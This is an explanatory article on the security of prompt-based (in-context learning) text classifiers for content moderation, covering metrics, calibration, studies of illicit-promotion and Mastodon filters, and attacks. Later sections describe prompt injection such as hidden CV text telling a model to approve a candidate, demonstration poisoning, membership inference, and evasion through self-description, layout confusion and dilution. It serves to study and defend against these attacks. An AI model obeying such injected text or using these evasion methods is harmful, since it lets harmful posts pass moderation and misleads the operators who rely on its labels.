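# The security of in-context learning for text classification in content moderation and other sensitive uses

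## How a prompt turns a language model into a text classifier

In-context learning (ICL) is a way of getting a large language model to do a task without retraining it, by putting a description of the task, and usually some worked examples, into the text it receives. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. If the text is a list of comments, each followed by a one-word label except the last, then the most probable next word is a label for the last comment, so the model works as a text classifier.

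Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam. Online platforms use it for content moderation, which means deciding which posts stay up, which come down and which go to a human reviewer. Researchers use it to count how many posts on a subject are negative. In many of these uses, the person who wrote the text has an interest in how it is labeled. For example, someone advertising counterfeit pills wants the advertisement to be labeled harmless. The security of a prompt-based classifier depends on how accurate its labels remain when some of the people whose text it processes try to undermine it, and on how much information it reveals to them.

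### One prompt, piece by piece

Suppose a local news site wants to screen its readers' comments. Its prompt might look like this:

```
Decide whether each comment is toxic or acceptable.
A toxic comment insults or threatens a person.

Comment: You have no idea how buses work, you clown.
Label: toxic

Comment: The new timetable is worse than the old one.
Label: acceptable

Comment: Only a fool would cycle to work in this weather.
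Label:
```

The first two lines are the task instruction. The two labeled comments are the demonstrations, which the site's software picks from a larger set called the demonstration pool. The comment about cycling is the test text, which a stranger has just typed. The words "Comment:" and "Label:" and the blank lines make up the prompt template, the fixed layout into which the software inserts the other parts.

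Although a human reader sees separate blocks here, the prompt is a single string in which line breaks are ordinary characters. Software splits that string into one sequence of tokens for the model, and no tag shows whether the site's staff or the stranger wrote a given token.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, a study of attacks on classifiers of this kind, write the prompt as

$$P = [t; D; x]$$

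where $t$ is the task instruction, $D$ the set of demonstrations and $x$ the test text. The semicolons stand for joining the pieces end to end. The predicted label is then

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} M(y \mid P)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of permitted labels, and $M(y \mid P)$ is the probability that the model assigns to label $y$ as the continuation of the prompt. The arg max is the label with the highest probability.

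The model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, not just the two labels, so the software has to rescale the label probabilities. Suppose the model gives "toxic" 0.12 and "acceptable" 0.48, and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other words. The software divides each label's probability by their sum, 0.60. This yields 0.20 for "toxic" and 0.80 for "acceptable", so the comment passes. He and colleagues normalise in this way, starting from the logarithms of the probabilities, the form in which models usually supply them. They look for the label names among the model's 50 most likely outputs and, in the rare case where none appears, count the prediction as wrong.

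When labels are several tokens long, the first token may not be enough to distinguish them. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a bank's categories "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which both begin with "card". The paper's software arranges the labels as a tree of tokens and runs the model once at each fork.

The model's probabilities can be biased, so the 0.80 may not mean an 80% chance of being right. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, one negative and one positive film comment as demonstrations, then a test text consisting only of "N/A". An unbiased classifier would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They traced such biases to the model favouring labels that are frequent among the demonstrations, labels that appear near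 the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data.

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy persists in models newer than GPT-3. Dhar and colleagues measured the average gap on eight classification tasks, including toxicity, and found 12.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen demonstrations. A small correcting model, which compares the language model's predictions on the demonstrations with their known labels, reduced the gap to 4.5 points. A platform that sends only "uncertain" posts to human reviewers, and uses the raw score to identify them, is relying on an uncalibrated measure.

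The terms for the number of demonstrations in a prompt go back to the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) recounts, and once models such as GPT-4o could take in 128,000, researchers began to try many-shot prompts, which have hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports gains that continue past 2,000 demonstrations. Adding demonstrations requires more computation, since the model has to process them as well as each new comment.

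### Where the rule is kept

The older way to build such a filter is fine-tuning. The developer collects labelled texts, often thousands of them, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, distinguishes fine-tuning, which computes gradients to update the weights, from in-context learning, which leaves them unchanged.

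In a fine-tuned classifier, the rule is spread over the model's weights, and no one can open the file and find the part that covers a particular insult. A prompt-based classifier keeps the site's own rule as ordinary text, in the instruction and demonstrations, and its weights can be the same ones that serve many other customers.

Suppose the news site decides that mocking cyclists as a group should count as toxic too. It can apply the new rule from the next comment by adding a sentence or a demonstration to the prompt, whereas with a fine-tuned classifier it would have to gather and label new examples, retrain, test and redeploy. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, used this flexibility to build a filter for toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. Its users can block a new category, or unblock an old one, by supplying as little as one example or one definition.

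An attacker who gains write access to the instruction or the pool can change the rule just as quickly, with no training run for a colleague to notice. A well-intentioned edit can also change verdicts it was not meant to affect. Zhao and colleagues changed only the order of four sentiment demonstrations given to a small version of GPT-3, and accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Later work cited by He and colleagues found that using more demonstrations reduces the effect of order. Even so, it would be prudent to test every edited prompt as a new classifier.

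### Counting the mistakes

Testing means comparing the classifier's labels with labels that people have checked. Take 1,000 comments, 100 of them harmful, and these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 93.5%, which is only 3.5 percentage points higher than a classifier that flagged nothing would score.

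Precision depends on how common harmful texts are. If 500 of the 1,000 comments were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 400 harmful comments and 25 harmless ones, raising its precision to 94%. Many test sets have this even split. He et al., for example, used 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic texts, and 2,800 of each kind for illicit promotion. On a site where one post in a hundred is harmful, a far larger share of the classifier's flags would be false alarms than its published precision on such a test set suggests.

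Someone who wants a forbidden post to stay up tries to lower recall on that post, while someone who wants a rival's harmless posts removed tries to raise the false positive rate. Most of the research is about lost recall.

### What an outsider can reach

An outsider normally can't touch the weights or the instruction. That leaves the test text, the demonstrations and the answers.

Anyone with an account can write the test text, because the platform invites users to post. Evasion means altering that text so that the classifier mislabels it but human readers still understand it. Older research on evasion mostly let the attacker submit repeated drafts and see the scores. He and colleagues assume a less capable attacker who can't see the model or test any text beforehand, reasoning that repeated probing of a live filter would raise alarms. An ordinary spammer with a new account fits this zero-query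 model fairly well, and prompt-based classifiers are much weaker against such a person than one would hope.

Demonstrations may be less safe than they look, because the operator chooses them but outsiders may have written them. A pool of demonstrations may come from a public dataset, from contractors, or from posts that users have reported and moderators have ruled on. In the last case, strangers wrote the texts and may have influenced the labels. An operator may still want to use such posts because they can make the classifier more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues moved their filter from tidy benchmarks to posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, its performance fell, and using real Mastodon posts as demonstrations helped to restore it.

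Demonstration poisoning means altering or planting demonstrations so that the classifier mislabels other people's texts or the attacker's own later texts. How many prompts include a planted example depends on how the software picks demonstrations. If it retrieves the ones most similar to each test text, the planted example appears mainly in prompts for texts that resemble it. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* notes that many-shot researchers tend to pick one random set and reuse it for every query. A planted example in such a set would appear in every prompt.

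More people can see the classifier's answers than an operator may expect. A commenter learns at least whether the comment appeared. A business that buys moderation as a service may get the label and confidence score for any text it sends. With enough answers, an attacker can go back to refining drafts by trial and error. Answers can also leak the demonstrations, because a model tends to respond a little differently to a text that is already in its prompt. Membership inference uses such differences to try to determine whether a particular text was among the demonstrations. This matters little for public film reviews, but a good deal for abuse reports or patients' comments.

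Prompt injection is a method in which someone supplies text as data and the model treats it as an instruction or as part of the prompt's structure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs, one of which contains hidden text directing the model to approve the candidate. In a moderation system, the same trick would be one way to evade the filter. Another is to misspell a slur, which involves no injection.

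### Why instruction and data are not separate

Programmers have met this problem before, with databases. A website that looks up a customer by name sends its database a command containing the name, written in the query language SQL. If the site pastes the visitor's text directly into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it. The database can then only compare that text with other names, whatever the visitor types.

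Telephone engineers used a similar fix a generation earlier. According to *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the network once carried its control signals on the same line as the voice, so callers could whistle commands into the handset. In the 1980s a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

A prompt has no placeholder or second channel to keep data separate from instructions. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the architecture, in which every token in the prompt passes through the same attention mechanism (the part of the model that lets each token affect the processing of others) and nothing built in marks some tokens as commands and others as material. David C similarly says that inside the model there is only ever the "next token". Chat services do wrap the operator's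 text and the user's text in different markers, but these are conventions the model learned in training, and they only make it more likely that the model will treat a passage as data.

A model may follow instructions in the text it is classifying even when no attacker put them there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) asked models to classify the sentiment of a short passage about a disappointing product launch, which ended with a stray request for the name for a group of crows. The right answer was "negative", but GPT-4 and several other models gave the sentiment and then added that a group of crows is called a murder. The researchers used 9,160 such cases to compute a separation score. The score covers only the cases where a model carries out the stray request when it is placed with the instructions, and it is the share of those cases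 in which the model ignores the request when it is placed in the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, where 100% would be perfect separation.

A carefully worded prompt that marked off the data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test cases, which may have inflated its score. Across the seven open models, the best prompts raised the average only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 95.5% but made the models markedly worse at carrying out simple requests that appeared in the instructions rather than the data.

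These models date from 2024, and the evidence since then that newer models have less of a problem is mixed at best. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless remarks that resembled instructions, such as leftover editing notes, in texts that models had to translate, polish or otherwise process. A model passed only if it did the job and ignored all three. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. Switching reasoning on recovered part of the loss in the largest model. The leading commercial models generally did better, but none was fully reliable.

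*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on prompts in which a user pastes a text for editing and types a casual remark on the line below. All 20 sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 32% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 19%. Adding a blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any model. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text cut those rates to 11.7% and 2%, and adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers cut both to zero. The task was editing, so the figures don't carry over to classifiers, but they suggest that the blank lines in the news site's prompt separate its parts far better for a human reader than for a model.

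Whether a real boundary is possible is still disputed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not amount to a hard security boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Others are trying to change the models themselves. LLMON trains them to act only on explicit calls that name a particular instruction and a particular block of data. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the numerical form in which data tokens enter the model, so the same word has a different form as data than as an instruction. It reports better separation scores across several model families, but these fall far short of the guarantee a database offers, which covers every possible input.

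In-context learning complicates any scheme that sorts a prompt into commands to obey and material to ignore. Demonstrations originate as data, often other people's posts, but their purpose in the prompt is to change what the model does, so they don't clearly fit either category.

If a classifier's software accepts only "toxic" or "acceptable" as an answer, an injected instruction can't make it send a message or spend money, as it might with an email assistant or a shopping agent. At worst, the classifier picks the wrong label, but that is what the author of a forbidden post wants.

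## Detecting illicit promotion and harmful posts with prompts

Sellers of drugs, weapons, stolen data and illegal gambling advertise on ordinary social networks, and many disguise their posts to get past filters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, ran a detector over Twitter for six months and found 12 million distinct posts of this kind, in five major languages and ten categories. About 90% were still online after two months. Sellers change their products and their wording, so filters need frequent updating, and the main attraction of ICL is that it is easy to update.

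The most detailed case for using ICL here comes from a March 2026 study of illicit promotion. Its co-author Xianghang Mi, of the University of Science and Technology of China, also co-wrote the Mastodon study by Zhang and colleagues and is the corresponding author of the evasion study by He and colleagues. One research group therefore produced much of the evidence both that these classifiers work well and that outsiders can mislead them. Publishing both findings suggests candour, but the two favourable studies use overlapping models and nearly the same prompt layout, so neither independently confirms the other.

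### Two hundred examples against 4,480

The illicit-promotion study used 5,600 labelled texts from search results and Twitter to test whether a model that sees examples only in its prompt can match the same model after fine-tuning. The model was Mistral, an open model with about seven billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

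They compared the results mainly by F1, a score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The invented news-site classifier described earlier, with 64% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 71%. If one comment in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, 1% precision and an F1 of about 2%. F1 does not count harmless texts that the classifier correctly passes and, like precision, it varies with how common harmful texts are.

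These are the study's results for two-way classification, illicit or benign. The fine-tuned rows show the best of three training lengths.

| Method | Labelled examples | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 128 per prompt | 92.3% | 95.5% | 93.9% | 7.3% | 94.1% |
| ICL | 200 per prompt | 93.8% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 5.8% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 280 | 76.9% | 97.5% | 85.4% | 30.1% | 83.1% |
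| Fine-tuned | 1,120 | 85.8% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 15.7% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 4,480 | 91.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 8.2% | 95.2% |

With 200 demonstrations, ICL came within a percentage point of the best fine-tuned model's accuracy and raised fewer false alarms. A model fine-tuned on only 280 texts flagged three in ten harmless texts, a rate few platforms would tolerate. Unlike ICL, which needs no training, fine-tuning also required care over when to stop, and a third pass through the 4,480 texts cut F1 from 95.2% to 91.8%.

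ICL compares less well on recall. The best fine-tuned model missed 1.2% of illicit texts, while the 200-example prompt missed 5.3%, more than four times as many. Lowering either classifier's threshold for flagging a text would catch more illicit texts but raise more false alarms, so the gap may partly reflect the thresholds used.

The study claims that ICL needs about 22 times fewer labelled examples, 200 rather than 4,480. But the 200 are only the examples in each prompt. The software chose them by semantic retrieval, which turns every text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and picks the demonstrations closest to the test text. Each test text gets its own 200, so the pool has to hold more than 200 labelled texts. A team with only 200 would use the same ones every time, and the 94.4% result doesn't cover that case. The team might not lose much, because the study also found that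 the advantage of retrieval over random choice shrinks from about 32 demonstrations upwards in two-way classification.

ICL with 64 demonstrations identified the kind of illicit promotion better than a model fine-tuned on 5,200 texts. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on easier tasks. They compared ICL with BERT, a small model from 2018 that developers still fine-tune for classification, on toxic comments, text-message spam and film-review sentiment. Their best ICL set-up averaged an F1 of 97.0% across the three tasks, compared with 95.9% for BERT. For each task, they reported the result from the number of demonstrations that scored best on the test set, which could account for some of the lead.

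Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*. They ran both methods on ten datasets in five languages, and ICL often did worse than fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuned model was much smaller. Their ICL models had 7 to 12 billion weights, and some of their fine-tuned ones had 125 million. The tasks included spotting partisan slant in news articles and harmful tweets about COVID-19. A plausible explanation for the different results is that Mistral can already recognize an advertisement for drugs with little prompting, whereas the meaning of "hyperpartisan" depends on the annotators, and a model needs many examples to learn it. Anyone choosing between the methods would have to test both on their own labels.

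### Goods the prompt has never mentioned

A filter that recognises only the goods in its examples will be out of date as soon as sellers switch to other goods. To test whether Mistral had this weakness, the illicit-promotion researchers gave it 64 randomly chosen demonstrations, half benign and half illicit, and withheld one of twelve illicit categories at a time. They tested it only on texts from the withheld category, and compared the results with those from prompts that included a few examples of the category and from prompts with no demonstrations.

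| Category | No demonstrations | Category withheld | Category included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 51.2% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Data theft | 69.2% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| Counterfeits | 68.3% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| Weapons | 66.0% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| Surrogacy | 75.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| Illegal marketing | 72.6% | 62.7% | 91.8% |

In seven of the twelve categories, withholding the category's own examples lowered detection by less than six percentage points. The most striking result was for fraud, where examples of other crimes raised detection from about half to 88%. Detection fell by 22 points for surrogacy and by 29 for illegal marketing, which the study calls "advertisement". Offers of surrogacy or of a better search ranking for a website read much like offers of lawful services, so examples of drug sales may do little to help the model recognize them. For pornography, money laundering and illegal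 marketing, the model did worse with examples from other categories than with none.

Every test text was illicit, so these figures measure recall. A prompt that made the model flag everything would have scored 100% throughout, and the test could not have detected this indiscriminate flagging.

The researchers also used the model to find categories nobody had listed. They asked it to name the illicit activity in each unlabelled text in its own words, and then to group the names. When the prompt included a list of known categories to choose from or add to, the model produced 197 different names, which yielded two new categories. Without the list, it produced 2,909 names, which yielded eight new categories, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. People still have to decide whether a new group is real and whether the platform's rules forbid it, but this method could save them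 a lot of reading.

### The field test

In a test closer to real use, the researchers collected 100,000 search results and 100,000 tweets, unlabelled and unfiltered, and ran the same Mistral classifier on all of them with 32 retrieved demonstrations. They then checked 1,000 randomly selected predictions from each platform by hand.

The 92.6% accuracy that the study's abstract attributes to this deployment comes from a separate test set, which the researchers curated to contain equal numbers of texts from the two sources. On the unfiltered tweets, recall was 92.4% and precision was 68.7%, so nearly a third of the tweets the classifier flagged were harmless. On the unfiltered search results, F1 was 83.9%, slightly below that of a detector built for search results.

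The curated set also favoured ICL in the comparison with older detectors. A random forest (a method that combines many simple decision trees) designed for search results reached 73.3% on this set, and a fine-tuned model designed for Twitter reached 83.4%. For each detector, half the test texts came from a platform it wasn't built for, while the ICL prompts could use labelled examples from both. The result shows that one prompt can cover two platforms, which is useful to an investigator following a seller from one to the other. It is much weaker evidence on whether a platform should replace a detector that works on its own posts.

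Among the tweets that only ICL flagged, 61.8% were illicit or borderline, compared with 45.7% of those that only the Twitter detector flagged. Many of the tweets ICL found used indirect language or new phrasing. The researchers recommend running ICL alongside older classifiers to find new material for people to review. They advise against relying on ICL alone, partly because it is slow with long prompts.

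### Order, position and labels

The order effect that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 also appears in Mistral, with no attacker involved. In the illicit-promotion study, researchers repeatedly shuffled the same demonstrations. The standard deviation of F1 across the shuffles was 4.8 percentage points with eight demonstrations, 1.5 with 16, and 0.6 with 64. Adding demonstrations helped much less when the model had to name the category, as the standard deviation stayed between about 1.3 and 1.8 points.

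*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effects of reordering demonstrations and choosing different ones in classification and text-generation tasks. Choosing different demonstrations changed the scores only about 14% more than reordering them did. People who build these prompts usually focus on which demonstrations to include, but on this evidence order deserves nearly as much attention. GPT-5-nano, a newer model, was more sensitive to order than the other small models in the comparison.

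Using more demonstrations protects against random shuffling but not against grouping by label. When the researchers grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy fell noticeably at 32 demonstrations and above. The classifier flagged many more harmless texts when the illicit demonstrations came last, next to the test text. Putting the benign ones last reduced false alarms but risked missing more illicit texts. A programmer could accidentally cause this by sorting the pool by label before building the prompt.

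*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal components. The attention mechanism favours demonstrations near the end of the prompt, and other components, which the paper calls brakes, counteract this. When the researchers disabled 24 of the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last. With the brakes working, reordering twelve demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right label unchanged. That average can hide large differences between orders, though, and a live classifier judges each post with only one order.

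Some models have the opposite bias. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a previous finding that ChatGPT mostly favoured labels listed earlier. An operator who corrects for a model's bias would have to measure it again after switching models.

Having labels at all also matters. In the illicit-promotion study, Mistral did worse with 32 demonstrations whose labels had been removed than with no demonstrations, and its false positive rate rose sharply. It tended to classify everything as illicit. Unlabeled drug advertisements mixed with ordinary messages seem to make the model more likely to flag text without helping it distinguish the two.

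They also swapped the labels, so that "benign" meant illicit and vice versa. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the model did badly because it relied on the ordinary meanings of the words. With 32 or more, it followed the swapped labels about as well as the normal ones. Enough examples can therefore override a word's normal meaning, which helps an operator with an unusual rule, but enough wrong labels could also override a sound rule.

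A single example can also strongly affect a model's answer. In another test, the researchers placed an exact copy of the test text, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Mistral, Llama and a small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 still answered almost perfectly, but Qwen's accuracy dropped as the number of unrelated examples increased.

### Filters that users can adjust

People disagree about what they want to see. One Mastodon user may want every angry post hidden, while another may want to read the arguments. *Promptimizer* (2025), a study of personal content filters, points out that people often have only a vague sense at first of what they want to avoid and struggle to turn it into a rule, though they can usually judge an example when they see it. A filter that learns from examples in its prompt suits them well.

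Zhang and colleagues built their adjustable filter on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They merged the toxicity, spam and sentiment datasets and had the model label each text harmful or benign. With 192 demonstrations, F1 was 91.8%, lower than when the model handled each kind of harm separately, mostly because it flagged more harmless texts. Adding written definitions of each kind of harm raised F1 to 93.4%.

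They then simulated a user who wanted to block a new category by removing every toxic comment from the demonstrations and testing whether the filter would still catch toxic comments. With enough examples of spam and negative reviews, it caught more than 98% of toxic comments without any toxic examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained few other examples, adding one or two toxic comments produced most of the available improvement. Performance on spam and negative reviews held steady.

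However, toxicity was new to the prompt but not to Llama, which had seen many insults in training and easily recognised them as harmful. The surrogacy result in the illicit-promotion study is probably a better guide to how the model handles a category that it does not already strongly associate with harm.

Unblocking, where the simulated user wanted toxic comments to pass, was harder. The researchers added a few toxic comments labelled "benign" to the prompt. One or two were enough when the prompt held few other demonstrations, but as the number of spam and sentiment examples grew towards 128, the model went back to blocking toxic comments. Adding eight relabelled comments and an instruction redefining toxicity as benign raised the success rate to about 99%, even with 128 other examples.

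This may not carry over to a real feed. The toxic comments came from Wikipedia discussions, the spam from text messages and the negative sentiment from film reviews. The model could have learned to pass anything that reads like a Wikipedia comment, and the results would not distinguish this from learning to tolerate insults. On a real feed, the posts a user wants to unblock look much like the ones that should stay blocked. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, tested more than 20 models under changing rules, and they struggled when a rule contradicted the judgements they had learned in training. So a request to hide a category will probably work more reliably than a request to unblock one.

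The third kind of user has seen one unpleasant post and wants to block similar ones. The researchers took 100 harmful texts from each dataset, made randomly altered copies and tested whether the filter blocked them. The filter blocked about 85% of the most heavily altered negative texts on its own and over 99% when the prompt included one altered copy. For spam, adding more copies could lower the success rate, which fell below 90% with four heavily altered copies, possibly because they differed so much from one another. Random alterations are a mild test because someone trying to get past a filter would choose alterations that work.

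### From benchmarks to real posts

The Mastodon posts were a harder test than any of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues labelled 3,000 of them by hand and ran the merged filter with 48 demonstrations. Its F1 fell from 88.7% on the benchmarks to 79.5%. Many posts belonged to more than one category, such as those that were both toxic and negative. Others were harmless but looked like spam because they were full of links and hashtags.

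The researchers labelled another 1,000 real Mastodon posts to replace the benchmark demonstrations, but the verdicts got slightly worse. The verdicts improved when each demonstration included a short explanation of why the post deserved its label. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote these explanations after being told the correct labels.

| Demonstrations | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
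|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark texts | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 79.5% |
| Mastodon posts | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.0% |
| Mastodon posts with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, while the share of harmful posts that the filter missed rose from 12% to 20%. That trade-off may suit someone filtering a personal feed but not a team looking for threats.

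It's hard to say what produced the gain, because the new prompt layout also had the model give its own reason before each label. That alone may improve its answers, though it takes more computation per post. The researchers didn't test benchmark texts with reasons, so the real Mastodon posts may have contributed little to the two-way verdict. They did help when the model had to name the kind of harm. F1 for spam rose from 30% with benchmark texts to 78% with Mastodon posts, and to 83% with Mastodon posts and reasons.

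The way the researchers chose the 3,000 posts also inflates the filter's recall. To avoid a test set with too few harmful posts, they ran the Llama filter over 15,000 random English posts. It flagged 2,384 and passed 12,616, and they took 1,500 from each group. Each post from the passed group therefore represents about 8.4 posts in the random sample, while each from the flagged group represents about 1.6.

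That allows a rough correction for the prompt with benchmark texts. Of the 1,202 harmful posts in the test set, the filter caught about 1,061 and missed about 141. If the caught posts came from the flagged group and the missed ones from the passed group, the random sample contained roughly 1,690 harmful posts that the filter caught and 1,190 that it missed. Recall is then about 59%, well below the reported 88%, and the false positive rate falls to about 5%. These estimates are approximate because the two runs may have used different random demonstrations, but it is clear that both rates should be lower.

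*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of another social network, Bluesky, found similar recall with much newer models. The team checked 1,000 random posts by hand, including any images, and judged 2.7% of them harmful. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached 67% recall and 55% precision with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, an F1 of 60%. GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 41%. The sample had only about 27 harmful posts, so a few different verdicts would shift these figures noticeably. On a separate set of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, both models had an F1 of 92%, so the score a vendor reports could depend heavily on which posts it used for testing.

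The prompted models still did much better than Bluesky's own moderation system, which had an F1 of 22% on the random posts because it caught only 12% of the harmful ones. They also did better than Llama Guard, which its developers had fine-tuned to spot unsafe prompts and AI outputs. Llama Guard scored 14% on the random posts, against 44% for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

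Majumdar and colleagues also compared written rules with examples of past decisions. Gemini 3.5 scored 60% with rules and 59% with the best choice of examples, but using examples cost about three times as much and took about three times as long. More detailed rules made the models flag less and agree more with the human reviewers, much as definitions did in the Mastodon study. So the case for using examples is weaker where a platform already has a detailed written policy, and stronger where its users or moderators can recognise a bad post but haven't been able to define one.

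A single score also hides differences between kinds of harm. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tests models on Bluesky posts without demonstrations in the prompt and reports results for posts on which all human reviewers agreed. For rudeness, recall was about 95% to 98%, with false positive rates of 4% to 9%. For threats and intolerance, the models almost never flagged a harmless post, but they missed a markedly larger share of harmful posts than they did for rudeness. An operator who checked only the overall score could deploy a filter without noticing that it misses many threats.

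## Evading the classifier through the text it judges

Nobody wrote the posts in those tests to get past a prompt-based classifier. Some of the sellers on Twitter were dodging Twitter's own filters, but had no reason to expect a language model prompted with examples. He and colleagues tested deliberate evasion of such a classifier by altering negative reviews, toxic comments and illicit advertisements in three ways, none of which requires the writer to try out drafts on the classifier. With the most effective alteration, a classifier that had caught between 88% and 96% of the harmful texts caught none of them.

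### What the attacker has to work with

The zero-query attacker in this study still knows what the classifier is for, and He and colleagues think it reasonable to assume some familiarity with the prompt layouts and label names that researchers publish. The attacker also has harmless texts of the same general kind, which for toxicity could come from any page of polite comments.

The study covers three tasks, each with two labels. The sentiment task uses sentences from film reviews, and the attacker wants a negative one to pass as positive. The other two tasks use toxic comments from the Jigsaw competitions, a common source of test data for toxicity filters, and illicit advertisements from search results and Twitter. In both, the attacker wants a harmful text to pass as benign.

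The main target was Llama 3.1 8B, the small model behind the Mastodon filter, with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations in its prompt. On unaltered texts, it caught 95.3% of the negative reviews, 88.4% of the toxic comments and 95.7% of the illicit advertisements. The researchers then tried the same alterations on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from August 2025. On unaltered texts, DeepSeek caught 97.9% of the negative reviews and 84.0% of the toxic comments, but only 74.8% of the illicit advertisements.

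### Three weaknesses in how the model reads a prompt

The simplest weakness is that a text's description of itself can change the label it receives. In the model's training data, a statement about a text is usually a fair guide to what people go on to say about it, but the statement in a moderation prompt may come from the one person with a motive to lie. A human moderator would take that into account. The model receives the claim in the same token stream as the operator's instruction and has no reliable way to discount it.

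Layout confusion arises because the model also has to infer where the test text begins and ends from the repeated pattern of texts and labels. If the test text resembles part of that pattern, the model may label the wrong passage. Its label can be accurate for that passage, which is harmless. Better judgement about toxicity wouldn't help much, because the model picks the wrong passage before it judges toxicity.

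The remaining weakness is dilution, in which harmless material outweighs a harmful part. Moderation rules usually depend on whether something is present at all. One threat makes a comment threatening, however many pleasant sentences surround it. If $h_i$ is the harmfulness of sentence $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule of this kind looks at the worst sentence:

$$H = \max_i h_i$$

A language model has no built-in step that takes the maximum score across sentences. Attention mixes information from the whole text into a single prediction, which can behave more like an average. Suppose one sentence scores 0.9 and nine others score 0.05 each. The maximum is 0.9, but the mean is 0.135, which most filters would pass. Models don't literally compute this mean, and good ones often notice the bad sentence, but the harmless text around it can still lower the score.

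An attacker can also make the harmless padding less visible to readers if the platform displays a post differently from the raw text it sends to the classifier. The researchers found that this did not make the padding less effective.

### Counting what gets through

The study measures each attack by the recall it destroys. The attack success rate (ASR) is the recall on the original texts minus the recall on the altered ones, and the relative attack success rate (rASR) divides this loss by the original recall:

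$$\text{ASR} = R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{altered}} \qquad \text{rASR} = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{altered}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

Llama's recall on toxic comments was 0.884. The self-description attack, with an ASR of 0.692, reduced it to 0.192. The test set had about 500 toxic comments, so the classifier went from catching about 442 of them to about 96. The rASR is 0.692 divided by 0.884, or 0.783, so the classifier missed 78% of the toxic comments it had caught before the attack.

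ASR and rASR can give different impressions of how robust a model is. On illicit promotion, self-description had an ASR of 0.789 against Llama and 0.602 against DeepSeek, largely because DeepSeek caught less of this content before the attack. The rASRs were much closer, at 0.825 and 0.804, so each model lost about four-fifths of what it had been catching.

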